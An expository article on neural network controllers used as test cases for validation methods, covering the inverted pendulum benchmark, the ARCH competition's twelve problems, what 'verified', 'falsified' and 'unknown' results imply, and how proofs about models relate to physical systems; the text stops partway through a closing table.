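# Neural network controllers as test cases for validation methods: why researchers choose them and what the results show

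## What a neural network controller is and how it is checked

A neural network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on data. It takes in the state of the system, or sensor data about it, and outputs a command such as a torque or an acceleration. Work on such controllers goes back to the 1960s (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*), and interest returned with deep learning because networks can express control strategies that would be very hard to write by hand. However, it is hard to predict what a network will do from the numbers inside it, and a mistake in a car or an aircraft can kill people. Trial runs can miss rare failures, so researchers have developed other methods for checking these controllers. They usually demonstrate a new method on a small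 network that controls a simulated pendulum, car or aircraft.

Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering. The *plant* is the system the controller acts on, or the equations that model it. The *state* is the list of numbers that, together with the controller's command, determines what the plant does next. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because each command changes the state, and the controller reads the new state before issuing the next command. A check also needs an *initial set*, which is the range of starting states it covers, and a *specification*, which is the precise requirement, such as keeping an angle within given bounds for a given time. A *benchmark* fixes the plant, controller, initial set and specification so that researchers can try several methods on the same problem.

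### The single pendulum

One of the smallest benchmarks in use is a pendulum that stands on its pivot instead of hanging from it. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which gives the results of a yearly friendly competition between tools that try to prove properties of neural network controllers. A ball of mass m sits at the end of a massless rod of length L, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque T. The angle θ measures how far the rod leans from upright, so θ = 0 means balanced. Writing θ′ for the angular velocity and θ″ for the angular acceleration, the equation of motion is

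θ″ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ′) / (mL²)

where g is the strength of gravity and c the friction at the pivot. The first term is gravity pulling the rod away from upright. The second is the motor's torque, less friction, divided by the pendulum's resistance to turning. The benchmark sets m = 0.5, L = 0.5, c = 0 and g = 1, and with those values the equation shrinks to θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T.

The state is the pair (θ, θ′). The initial set contains every state with an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians and an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. The pendulum therefore starts 57 to 67 degrees from upright, either at rest or falling outwards. The controller updates the torque every 0.05 seconds. The specification is that θ must stay between 0 and 1 radians from 0.5 to 1 second.

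Without torque (T = 0), the pendulum falls. At θ = 1.175 it accelerates away from upright at 2 sin 1.175, or about 1.85 rad/s². Even from the most favourable start, at rest at an angle of 1.0, it drifts out to about 1.2 by 0.5 seconds. A constant torque also fails. From the worst corner of the initial set (angle 1.175, velocity 0.2), it has to be at least about 0.5 units to bring the angle down to 1 in time. From the mildest corner (angle 1.0, at rest), that same torque swings the pendulum past upright before 0.9 seconds, which breaks the lower bound. The controller therefore has to vary the torque with the state.

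The network that does this is tiny. JuliaReach's *Inverted Pendulum*, a worked example from the makers of one of the competing tools, uses a network with two inputs (angle and velocity), two hidden layers of 25 neurons and one output (the torque). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise, which engineers call a ReLU. Counting one offset per neuron, the network has 751 adjustable numbers. It learned by imitating an expert's commands, a method called behaviour cloning. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) produced the expert's commands with the linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that weighs deviation from the target against control effort. So this network copies a controller that engineers already knew how to build.

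The torque stays constant between updates while the pendulum keeps moving. This is called *sample-and-hold*, or zero-order hold in some papers, such as *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026). Whether the torque is held or updated continuously can decide the verification result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that the pendulum meets its requirement when the torque is held for 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that updates continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum misses the half-second deadline.

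Time itself needs a similar choice. Many tools replace the continuous motion with a sequence of steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define the next state as the present state plus the time step multiplied by a rate of change, and that rate adds up the plant's own motion, the effect of the command and any disturbance. For the pendulum, without disturbances, the rule reads

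θ(next) = θ + 0.05 θ′

θ′(next) = θ′ + 0.05 (2 sin θ + 8T)

Suppose the pendulum starts at (1.175, 0.2) and the network outputs a torque of −0.6. The rule gives a new angle of 1.185 and a new velocity of about 0.05, which are the network's next inputs. Twenty such steps cover the full second. Under the continuous equation, the angle after the first step is about 1.181. The difference is small, but Sidrane and colleagues warn that a continuous system and its stepwise version are different problems whose results are not directly comparable.

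The example leaves out much of what a real pendulum would involve. With Earth's gravity of 9.81 m/s² and a half-metre rod, the outward acceleration at the edge of the initial set would be about 18 rad/s², ten times the benchmark's figure. The model omits friction, wind and flexing of the rod. It also assumes that the network receives the exact angle and velocity, and that the motor instantly delivers whatever torque the network outputs. The requirement is modest too. It applies only between 0.5 and 1 second and allows a lean of up to 1 radian, or 57 degrees, so a controller could satisfy it and drop the pendulum a moment later. Everett notes that a gap usually remains between the models that engineers design with and the systems they deploy, but this pendulum has no deployed system to compare with the model.

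### Proof, search and estimation

*Validation*, in the broad sense, means finding out whether a system behaves acceptably. For the pendulum, this can be any of three tasks.

*Verification* means proving the requirement, which is that θ stays between 0 and 1 throughout the half-second window for every start in the initial set. No number of simulations can prove this, because there are infinitely many starts, so the tools work with sets of states. A tool takes the rectangle of starting states, bounds the torques the network could output anywhere in it, and computes a region that must contain every state the pendulum could be in 0.05 seconds later. It then repeats this from each new region, for twenty steps in all. The *reachable set* is the set of all states the closed loop can enter, and the tool's regions contain all of it plus some states the loop cannot enter. If θ lies between 0 and 1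 everywhere in the regions from 0.5 seconds onwards, the requirement holds for every start. Smaller rectangles give tighter bounds, so JuliaReach splits the pendulum's initial set into 12 boxes and treats each one separately.

The second task is *falsification*, the search for a single run that breaks the requirement, called a *counterexample*. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a search over disturbances in the system's surroundings. The pendulum benchmark has no disturbances, so the search can vary only the starting state. Starting states can be sampled blindly, but it is better to give each run a score, called its robustness, and look for starting states that lower it. For the pendulum, a natural score is the smallest distance between θ and the nearer of the two bounds during the window, counted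 as negative once θ is outside. A run that comes closest to a bound at θ = 0.97 scores 0.03, while one that peaks at θ = 1.01 scores −0.01 and is a counterexample.

Tools have proved that the requirement holds throughout the benchmark's initial set, so any counterexample must lie outside it. JuliaReach shows one nearby: when the same network starts at angle 1.2 and velocity 0.2, θ is still above 1 just after the half-second mark. This starting angle is only 0.025 radians, or about one and a half degrees, above 1.175, the largest the proof covers.

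The third task is to estimate the *failure probability*, the chance that a run breaks the requirement when starting states and disturbances follow a stated distribution. The benchmark doesn't state a distribution, so one has to be chosen. If the starting angle is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2, and the velocity anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the verified rectangle covers 87.5% of the possible starts, so the failure probability is at most 12.5%. It is above zero because starts very close to the known counterexample also fail. Simulating many random starts and counting the failures would give a more precise estimate. The same network would have a lower failure probability if the starting angles clustered near 1.0.

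Estimates of this kind require many runs when failures are rare. After a thousand random runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is high for a system that runs all day. Corso and colleagues also list the task of finding the most likely failure, which falls between search and estimation and, like estimation, needs a distribution.

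A proof needs the equations of the plant and the network's parameters. Search and estimation need only a simulator that takes a starting state and returns a run, so they can still be used on systems far too large or too opaque for proof.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A proof tool can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, uses these terms, as does the ARCH competition.

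"Verified" means that the tool's enlarged regions satisfy the specification. The true reachable set lies inside these regions, so it satisfies the specification too. The result applies only to the model, initial set and time span that the tool examined, and it assumes that the software is correct and handles rounding errors properly.

"Falsified" means that the tool has found a concrete run that breaks the requirement. Ordinary simulations accumulate small numerical errors, so a simulated violation is not quite enough proof. CORA, another tool in the 2026 competition, first simulates random runs. When one violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before reporting the violation.

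"Unknown" covers everything else. Typically, the enlarged regions extend beyond the permitted band, but the tool has no confirmed counterexample. The part outside the band may contain states that the pendulum can enter, or it may only be slack in the bounds. Sidrane and colleagues call a violation that exists only in the slack a spurious counterexample. Because the tool cannot determine which case it is in, "unknown" is evidence of neither danger nor safety.

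Sidrane and colleagues compared their tool, OVERT, with a second tool, NNV, on the earlier version of the pendulum, which used a 0.1-second step and required the angle to stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. OVERT proved this in 99 seconds. NNV ran for 483 seconds on the same network and could not prove the requirement, even though it held, because NNV's regions had grown far too large. Over the first 20 steps they were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's. The comparison is not entirely even-handed, since Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete time steps to NNV themselves.

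A sound tool cannot prove the present requirement for all angles up to 1.2, because a real violation exists. Unless the tool finds a counterexample, it will report the same "unknown" that it would give for a safe controller with loose bounds. When a proof fails, JuliaReach's code prints that the property "may be violated". It prints that the property "is violated" only when a run confirms the violation.

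The usual remedy is to split the initial set into smaller pieces and try again, as the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial does automatically. Halving the set along every dimension gives 4 pieces for the pendulum's two state variables but 4,096 for an aircraft model with twelve, so splitting does not always produce a proof.

### Why the network alone is not enough

Many researchers verify neural networks on their own, outside a control loop. This work has its own yearly competition, VNN-COMP, which Sasaki and colleagues describe as complementary to their own competition. A typical result is that the output stays within a certain range for all inputs in a certain range. For the pendulum, it might be that the network outputs a torque between −0.7 and −0.55 for every state in the initial set.

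That would be a true and rigorous statement about the network, but it would not settle whether the pendulum gets back in time. If the benchmark's pendulum starts at the worst corner of the initial set and a torque from that range is held for half a second, it comes back inside 1 radian. If the mass of the ball is doubled, the theorem about the network's outputs is still true, but each unit of torque has half the effect, and even at −0.7 the angle after half a second is about 1.16 radians. The requirement concerns the angle, which depends on the plant as much as on the network. Corso and colleagues make the general point that safety requirements usually describe a system together with its surroundings, so the check has to cover both.

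The loop also makes the calculation harder. When a tool checks a network alone, it bounds the output only once. In a closed loop, the output affects the next input, so any overestimate in the first bound widens the set of states the tool must consider at the second step, which loosens the second bound, and so on. Everett identifies this compounding as a basic difficulty of the subject. Akinwande and colleagues report that verifiers for isolated networks already scale to large networks on graphics processors, while the best closed-loop tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics that autonomous systems require.

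### Four claims

A proof, counterexample or estimate for the pendulum is a result about one small closed loop, but people may take it as evidence on four separate questions: whether the method works, whether this network meets this requirement in this model, whether the physical system meets it, and whether learned controllers in general are safe. A "verified" result for the pendulum directly answers the second question, but any conclusion about the other three needs a separate argument.

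## Which systems became standard and why they are chosen

Pole balancing was a test for learning controllers decades before researchers began to verify them. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Anderson used a pole hinged to a moving cart to test a program that could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force and had to learn from its failures which pushes kept the pole up. OpenAI later included this cart-pole in Gym, a public collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. Gym also contains the mountain car, which is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to rock back and forth to build up speed, and the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

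*Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) was meant to supply the first common set of problems for comparing the handful of methods that could then verify a plant and a network together. It took all three problems from Gym and added a cart and pendulum with simplified linear equations, a quadrotor, a car with adaptive cruise control, and eight smaller systems from earlier work by Dutta and others. The plants had two to six state variables, and the networks had from eleven to a few hundred neurons.

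In Gym, these problems test whether a learning method can find a controller that, for example, balances the pole. Verification researchers reuse them to test whether a tool can establish that an existing controller works. A problem can be easy for learning but hard for verification, which matters for some of the criticism below.

The ARCH competition added its category for neural network controllers in the same year. According to the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) attempted five problems, and the organisers did not rank them because the problems were so diverse and the category was new. For the eighth edition, in 2026, Sasaki and colleagues used the same twelve problems as in 2025, and none of the four participating tools had competed in 2019. The cruise control problem still has the starting ranges and the requirement that Manzanas Lopez and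 colleagues gave it. The mountain car and acrobot problems are no longer included, and the cart-pole and quadrotor problems now use different models.

The same few systems appear in teaching material. VeriVITAL's *Control Systems*, a tutorial for NNV, covers cruise control, emergency braking and the inverted pendulum. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook for advanced students by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, presents falsification, failure probability estimation and reachability in one framework. MIT Press has announced it for November 2026. A JuliaCon talk based on the book, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), used the example of two aircraft on a collision course, where observation errors can cause the controller to make a bad manoeuvre. The speaker used a neural network controller written in Python to show that the methods work on a black box. The book's examples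 may use other controllers.

### The twelve problems

The table lists the competition's 2026 problems. "Not given" means that Sasaki and colleagues leave the detail out of their description.

| System | State variables | Network | Training | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 hidden layers of 25 neurons | Imitation of an expert controller | Lean between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 s |
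| Double pendulum | 4 | Not given | Same method as the single pendulum | Angles and velocities within fixed bounds for 1 s or 0.4 s, depending on the network |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Not given | Not given | Cart position, pole angle and angular velocity within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | Based on model predictive control | Safe distance from a braking car for 5 s |
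| TORA | 4 | 3 networks, each with 3 hidden layers | Model predictive control for one network; not given for the others | Stay within bounds for 20 s, or reach a goal region within 5 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 | Imitation of model predictive control | Reach a small region around the origin within 10 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | Not given | Reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, over 5 s |
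| Airplane | 12 | Not given | Imitation of an expert controller | Sideways position and three attitude angles within ±1 for 2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | Imitation of a known nonlinear controller | Avoid an unsafe region for 3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | Reinforcement learning | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | Reinforcement learning, by two methods | Avoid an obstacle and be in the goal region at 6 s |
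| Collision avoidance (VerticalCAS) | 3, plus the last advisory | 9 networks with 5 hidden layers of 20 | Not given | Stay more than 100 ft above or below another aircraft over 10 one-second steps |

Model predictive control, which recurs in the training column, is a conventional control method. At each step, it uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of different commands over a short period, then applies the first command of the best plan. This planning takes computing time, while a network trained to imitate it only needs to evaluate its layers.

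TORA stands for translational oscillations by a rotational actuator. A cart on a frictionless surface is attached to a wall by a spring, and inside the cart a weight turns on an arm. The controller can only turn the arm, and it has to use the weight's motion to steady the cart. With x₁ and x₂ for the cart's position and velocity, x₃ and x₄ for the arm's angle and angular velocity, and u for the command, the equations are

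x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃

x₃′ = x₄

x₄′ = u

The factor 0.1 makes the cart awkward to control. The arm can change the cart's acceleration by at most 0.1, while the spring accelerates the cart by 1 when it is one unit from its rest position. There is no friction, so without the arm's effect the cart would oscillate forever.

### Equations, simulators and files

The most practical reason for choosing such systems is that they leave more time for validation. The *Final Project* page for Stanford's 2026 course on validating safety-critical systems strongly recommends a system with an existing simulator or model, or one that students can easily model themselves, so that they don't spend 90% of their time on the simulator and only 10% on validation. Researchers demonstrating a new method probably choose systems for the same reason, though this is an inference.

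The equations for the standard systems had already been published. JuliaReach traces TORA to a 1996 control engineering paper and the quadrotor to a 2008 technical report. Tools that compute reachable sets need such equations, so a system almost has to have published equations to be used as a test case for them.

Ready-made equations can differ greatly from the machine they are named after. In the airplane benchmark, the mass, the three main moments of inertia and the strength of gravity are all set to 1. For simplicity, Sasaki and colleagues fold the aerodynamic forces into three forces that the controller sets directly, along with three turning moments. A real autopilot moves control surfaces and changes engine power, and the resulting forces depend on airspeed and attitude. The benchmark is a rigid body that the network can push and twist in any direction. It may still be a good test of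 whether a tool can handle twelve state variables, but we can learn very little about aircraft from a proof about it.

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made availability an explicit criterion when they chose systems for *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*. They wanted to compare learned controllers with conventional ones on systems closer to industrial practice, but found few candidates because companies treat most industrial control systems as confidential intellectual property. So they searched the research literature and the examples that come with MATLAB's control toolboxes. A system had to be open, so that they could replace its controller, and well documented, so that they could configure it and design suitable rewards for training. It also had to reflect industrial complexity and run in Simulink, a modelling environment widely used in industry. Nine systems met these criteria, including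 cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, a wind turbine and a steam condenser.

The demands for openness and for industrial complexity conflict. If companies keep most of their real systems secret, the open ones are likely to be unusual, and a vendor's toolbox example has to be clear enough to teach with. Song and colleagues report the number of blocks in each Simulink diagram, a common measure of complexity. The water tank, with 919 blocks, ranks as the most complex of their nine systems, and the rocket landing, with 175, is among the simplest. This ranking makes it doubtful that block counts measure how hard a system is to control or check. Still, their selection includes kinds of plant that the competition lacks, such as chemical and thermal processes.

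Open files also let others check and reuse the work. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues released their models in Simulink and in the format of SpaceEx, an established reachability tool, and their networks in formats including ONNX, a common exchange format. Sasaki and colleagues say that one reason to trust the competition's results is that its code is public.

Researchers probably also choose these systems because they are fast to simulate and easy to plot, although none of these papers gives either reason. Search and estimation may need thousands of runs, which take little time when the plant is a few equations. A pendulum's whole state fits on a flat diagram, so a reader can see the reachable set and the forbidden region together. Plots of larger systems show less of the state. For example, CORA's plot for the quadrotor shows altitude against time and leaves out the other eleven state variables.

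### A conventional controller to copy or compare with

Every system that Song and colleagues selected comes with a conventional controller. Five use model predictive control, and the others use variants of older feedback methods, such as PID control, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Without a conventional controller for comparison, a failure of the learned controller could mean either that the network is bad or that the task is too hard for any controller.

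In the competition, engineers more often used the conventional controller to train the network. At least seven of the twelve problems have a network derived from an existing control method: the two pendulums, cruise control, TORA, the unicycle, the airplane and attitude control. This produces a competent network quickly, because nobody has to design rewards or wait for a learner to find a solution by trial and error, and the researcher can move on to the validation method. That last part is again an inference, since Sasaki and colleagues describe how the networks were trained but not why they chose those methods.

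The drawback is that these cases leave out the usual reason for using a network, a control strategy too hard to write by hand. If a system already has a satisfactory controller, an engineer worried about safety could simply use that one. Speed can be a reason to replace model predictive control with a network, but for the pendulum even that hardly applies. The rule

T = −0.75θ − 0.5θ′

has two constants where the benchmark's network has 751 adjustable numbers. With the same 0.05-second updates, it also meets the requirement. From the worst starting corner it brings the angle below 1 radian in about 0.35 seconds, and the pendulum doesn't cross the upright position before the check ends.

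The best reason for using a network here is that it is difficult to analyse. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, like Sasaki and colleagues, give this difficulty as a motive for their work. An engineer can analyse the two-constant rule by hand, but not the network. Using the network to control a well-understood plant therefore isolates the part that the new method is supposed to handle. This is a good reason to test a tool on the pendulum, but it doesn't show that the pendulum needs a neural network.

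### How easy tasks and loose definitions creep in

Before the verification benchmarks existed, critics complained that balancing a pole is too easy a task to tell good methods from poor ones, and that researchers define the task differently from paper to paper. The two-constant rule above supports the first complaint.

A claim that a tool "verified the inverted pendulum" could refer to several different systems. The 2019 suite had two versions of the cart-pole. In one, the equations are linear, the pole starts up to 0.2 radians from upright and the network has eleven neurons. In the other, the equations are nonlinear, the pole starts within 0.05 radians of upright and the network has four layers with 24, 48, 12 and 2 neurons. The 2026 competition has a third cart-pole, with a different pole and a far stricter target, and a single pendulum with no cart.

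The wording of the 2019 nonlinear version also has a problem. The pole must reach the upright position and stay there, but the controller can only push left or right with full force. Either push tips an upright pole, so a controller that acts at intervals can keep the pole near upright but cannot hold it exactly there. Researchers who use this benchmark therefore have to choose how far the pole may deviate from upright, and different groups may choose different limits.

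Cruise control is an example of a scenario that sounds dangerous but has an undemanding requirement. The car in front brakes, and the following car must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times its own speed in metres per second. In the least favourable start, the cars are 79 metres apart, the front car is doing 32 m/s and the following car 30.2 m/s, so the required distance is about 52 metres. Over the next five seconds, the front car covers about 139 metres. If the following car's controller outputs zero throughout and so never brakes, the car covers about 150.5 metres. The gap is then roughly 67 metres, which is still 15 metres more than required. The car would get too close shortly before seven seconds, after the five-second check has ended.

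So a proof for this benchmark establishes that the network doesn't do something harmful, such as accelerating hard towards the car in front, but not that it brakes when it should. A tool has to bound the network's outputs to complete the proof, but fairly loose bounds may be enough because the margin is so large.

Other requirements are much tighter. The docking spacecraft's speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance from its target. In the nearest corner of the initial set, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s. If it starts there at that speed and is heading straight for its target, it has to slow down within seconds, because the limit falls as it gets closer.

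### What the tools can handle

The choice of benchmarks also depends on what existing tools can handle. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use only networks with ReLU neurons in the hidden layers and a linear output, and they write that this structure makes the networks more amenable to existing verification methods. The systems probably have few state variables for a similar reason, since the computation needed to split an initial set rises steeply with each added dimension, but they don't say so.

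The later suite is less restricted and includes networks with smooth activation functions (the rules neurons apply to their weighted sums of inputs) and plants with twelve state variables. But the larger plants start from small sets of initial states. Six of the quadrotor's twelve variables are exactly zero at the start, as are six of the airplane's. In attitude control, every variable starts within a range 0.01 wide. A proof from such a set covers a very small part of the situations a vehicle would meet in use.

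In the collision avoidance problem, the network issues an advisory, such as "do not climb", and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The requirement covers every possible choice, but some tools can't follow all these branches efficiently. Sasaki and colleagues therefore allow a simpler version in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. A proof for the middle acceleration is weaker than the original requirement because it leaves out pilots who respond more weakly or more strongly.

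The competitors agree on the problems in an online forum that anyone can join. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that reaching consensus took compromises and that the chosen problems may favor some tools over others. The report lists ten of its thirteen authors as developers of the four competing tools. It makes sense for tool builders to choose the problems, because they know which ones are well posed and have to run them. But a problem that none of their tools can attempt has no obvious advocate, so the suite is likely to be a better guide to what current tools can do than to what users of learned controllers need.

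Sasaki and colleagues designed the navigation problem to show how training affects the ease of verification, so two networks steer the same robot past the same obstacle. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which should make it less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The simple plant is an advantage here because any difference in the results must come from the networks.

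### The case for keeping the problems fixed

The main reply to these criticisms is that progress can be measured only if the problems stay the same. In *ReachNN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) compared their method with two earlier tools, Sherlock and Verisig, on test problems taken from related work. On several of the plants they ran networks with different activation functions, which showed that Sherlock could handle only networks with ReLU activations and Verisig only networks with smooth ones. One of their problems, TORA, reappears in the 2026 competition with the same starting ranges and goal region, so a developer can compare a new tool with seven years of earlier results on it.

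Verifying cruise control, for example, became about a hundred times faster over that period. In 2019 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed an average of 305 seconds with NNV on a desktop computer. In 2026 CORA took about 3 seconds for the same requirement and starting ranges and a network of the same size. The tools and computers differ, so the gain can't be credited to better algorithms alone. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's developers also tuned its settings for each benchmark. A user with a new system would have to find suitable settings first.

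The competition now runs all tools on the same hardware, which removes one of these uncertainties when comparing results from the same year. Results from different years are still comparable only if the problem has stayed the same, which is not always the case. The pendulum benchmark, for example, has changed since 2021.

A fixed suite also becomes less informative over time. In 2026, CORA found a proof or a counterexample for all but two of its 23 test instances, although for the cart-pole it had to shrink the initial set first. Once most answers are known, repeating the same problems mainly measures speed. Keeping the old problems and adding harder ones would preserve the comparison with earlier years, and the additions could include cases that current tools fail on.

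## What a result about one controller can imply

A proof about the single pendulum covers infinitely many runs, while a counterexample is one run. Either result can support conclusions about the validation method, a physical pendulum or learned controllers in general, but each conclusion depends on a different premise.

### The logical form of a proof and a counterexample

Let X₀ be the initial set, W the disturbances that the benchmark allows, H the length of the check, and S(t) the set of states that the requirement permits at time t. A correct "verified" result means that

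for every start in X₀, every disturbance in W and every time t from 0 to H, the state x(t) is in S(t).

A counterexample means that

for some start in X₀, some disturbance in W and some time t from 0 to H, the state x(t) is not in S(t).

For the pendulum, H is 1 second, and S(t) restricts θ only from 0.5 seconds onwards.

A proof carries over to any smaller initial set, weaker disturbance or shorter time span, but not to anything larger. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the full initial set, in which six state variables range from −0.4 to 0.4. It succeeded when they ranged from −0.004 to 0.004, a set with a trillionth of the volume.

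The scope of a proof also depends on how the tool models disturbances. The unicycle benchmark adds an error of up to 0.0001 to the car's acceleration. JuliaReach models this error as an unknown constant, so its proof covers every constant error up to that size, but not errors that vary during the run.

A counterexample found in one initial set also applies to any larger set that contains it. It doesn't show how common failures are or how well the controller performs otherwise. The airplane network fails from the corner of the initial set where every variable has its highest value. The airplane starts there 1 unit from the limit, already moving sideways at about 1.27 units per second. Under the network's control, it crosses the limit within 0.7 seconds, but less extreme starting states may not lead to failure.

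Finding a counterexample for one controller but not another doesn't show that the first is worse if the two face different requirements. The double pendulum has two networks, which the organisers label "less robust" and "more robust". Two tools verified the less robust network, and three found counterexamples for the more robust one. But the more robust network has to keep angles and velocities within ±1.5, while the less robust one is allowed a range of −1.7 to 2. The more robust network also has to stay within its limits for a shorter time.

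Other requirements set a deadline, such as that the unicycle must reach its goal region within 10 seconds. A proof has to show that it does so from every start and under every disturbance. A single run can still refute this, because 10 seconds of simulation are enough to see that the unicycle hasn't arrived. Corso and colleagues point out that refuting a requirement that something good eventually happens, with no deadline, takes a formal argument.

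### Soundness needs a theorem, usefulness needs a trial

A verification method is *sound* if the requirement holds whenever the method returns "verified". Soundness is a mathematical property of the algorithm, proved once for every network the algorithm accepts, so a case study adds nothing to the proof. If a sound method returns "verified" for the pendulum, then this network meets this requirement in this model.

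A case study can show whether the method finishes and whether it returns anything better than "unknown", neither of which the theorem guarantees. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) compared their algorithm with five existing solvers on two prototype collision avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 ReLU neurons. They posed eight simple questions and allowed four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in under 10 seconds, while CVC4 and Z3, two general-purpose logic solvers, answered none.

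CVC4 and Z3 had an advantage in soundness because they calculate with exact fractions, while Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues proved the abstract algorithm sound, but they acknowledge that their program doesn't have the same guarantee. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth, which makes a wrong answer less likely but still possible.

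Trials therefore provide some evidence that a program, as opposed to an algorithm, is correct. If two tools contradict each other on the same problem, at least one is wrong. In the 2026 competition, three tools agreed that the airplane violates its requirement. Agreement is weaker evidence when tools share components, as immrax and CROWN-Reach do. Results can also be misreported. Sasaki and colleagues' table marks immrax's attitude control result as falsified, but their text describes it as verified.

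### Why worst-case hardness says little about a given network

Katz and colleagues also showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which is the best-known result on the difficulty of the task. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to confirm, but an algorithm that always found one in polynomial time would also solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

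The reachability problem is to decide whether some input within given linear bounds produces an output within given linear bounds. To check a requirement, one uses the output bounds to describe the forbidden outputs. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof that this problem is NP-complete.

The first half of the argument shows that the problem is in NP. Each ReLU neuron is on if its input sum is positive and off otherwise. Guessing which neurons are on turns the network into a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ possible guesses.

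The second half shows that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, by building networks that encode logic puzzles. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and groups of neurons compute "not" and "or". The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs such as 0.3. Sälzer and Lange therefore attach to each input x a small piece of network that computes

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

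z is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring z = 0 forces x to be one of those two values. The problem is still hard with a single layer and one output. Checking a closed loop is at least as hard in general, because when the plant's next state equals the controller's command, checking one step is the same problem.

NP-completeness concerns the whole family of networks as they grow. Any given algorithm will probably be too slow on some of them, but the result doesn't identify which. Sälzer and Lange note that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness, so they belong to a class with hard members, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify.

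The pendulum's network is easy to verify. Its 50 hidden neurons allow 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about a million billion, but most of these can never occur. Because the network has two inputs, each of the 25 neurons in the first layer switches along a straight line in the input plane, and 25 lines cut a plane into at most 326 pieces. Within each piece, the 25 neurons in the second layer also switch along straight lines, which cut it into at most 326 smaller pieces. The network therefore has at most 326 × 326, or 106,276, patterns. Verification tools use approximate bounds instead of listing these patterns, and CROWN-Reach verified the whole one-second run in 0.65 seconds.

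Katz and colleagues saw something similar in larger networks. After Reluplex had tentatively set the states of about 10% of the neurons, those states often determined the rest. But running times still varied widely, even though all the networks had 300 neurons. Checking one property took an average of about 5 minutes per network for 42 networks. Checking another took about 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks and hit the time limit on four more.

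Training also affects how long verification takes. In the competition's navigation problem, CORA needed 412 seconds for the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds for the same-sized network trained on sets of states. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the theorem or the neuron count, so they have to run the tool to find out.

### From the model to the physical system

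*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, states that guarantees hold in the ideal model, and that what they imply about reality depends on how well the model describes it. Everett writes that formal verification provides assurance that the real system will meet its specification. If taken literally, this is too strong, because it leaves out that condition.

A proof about a model carries over to the physical system if the model's runs include every run of that system. One way to ensure this is to treat the mismatch between the model and the plant as a disturbance. A tool can add an arbitrary error of size up to d to the model's rate of change and prove the requirement for every such error. The proof then covers the physical plant if its true rate of change is always within d of the model's equations.

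If the original proof ignored the mismatch, it is still possible to bound its effect afterwards. Suppose the model and the plant start in the same state, and let e be the distance between their states at time t. Suppose also that the closed-loop model has *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that two states a distance r apart have rates of change that differ by at most L × r. The gap can then grow for two reasons: the plant's equations are wrong by up to d, and the two runs are now in different states, which adds up to L × e. So

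e′ ≤ d + L e

Starting from e = 0, the largest gap this allows is

e(t) ≤ d (exp(Lt) − 1) / L

The same bound holds with sample-and-hold if L includes the effect of the held command. For the benchmark pendulum, L = 2 when the torque follows a schedule fixed in advance, and d = 0.05 would be an error of 0.05 rad/s² in acceleration. The middle column below gives the bound for these values.

| Time | General bound, L = 2 | Bound if runs converge at rate 2 |
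|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.043 | 0.016 |
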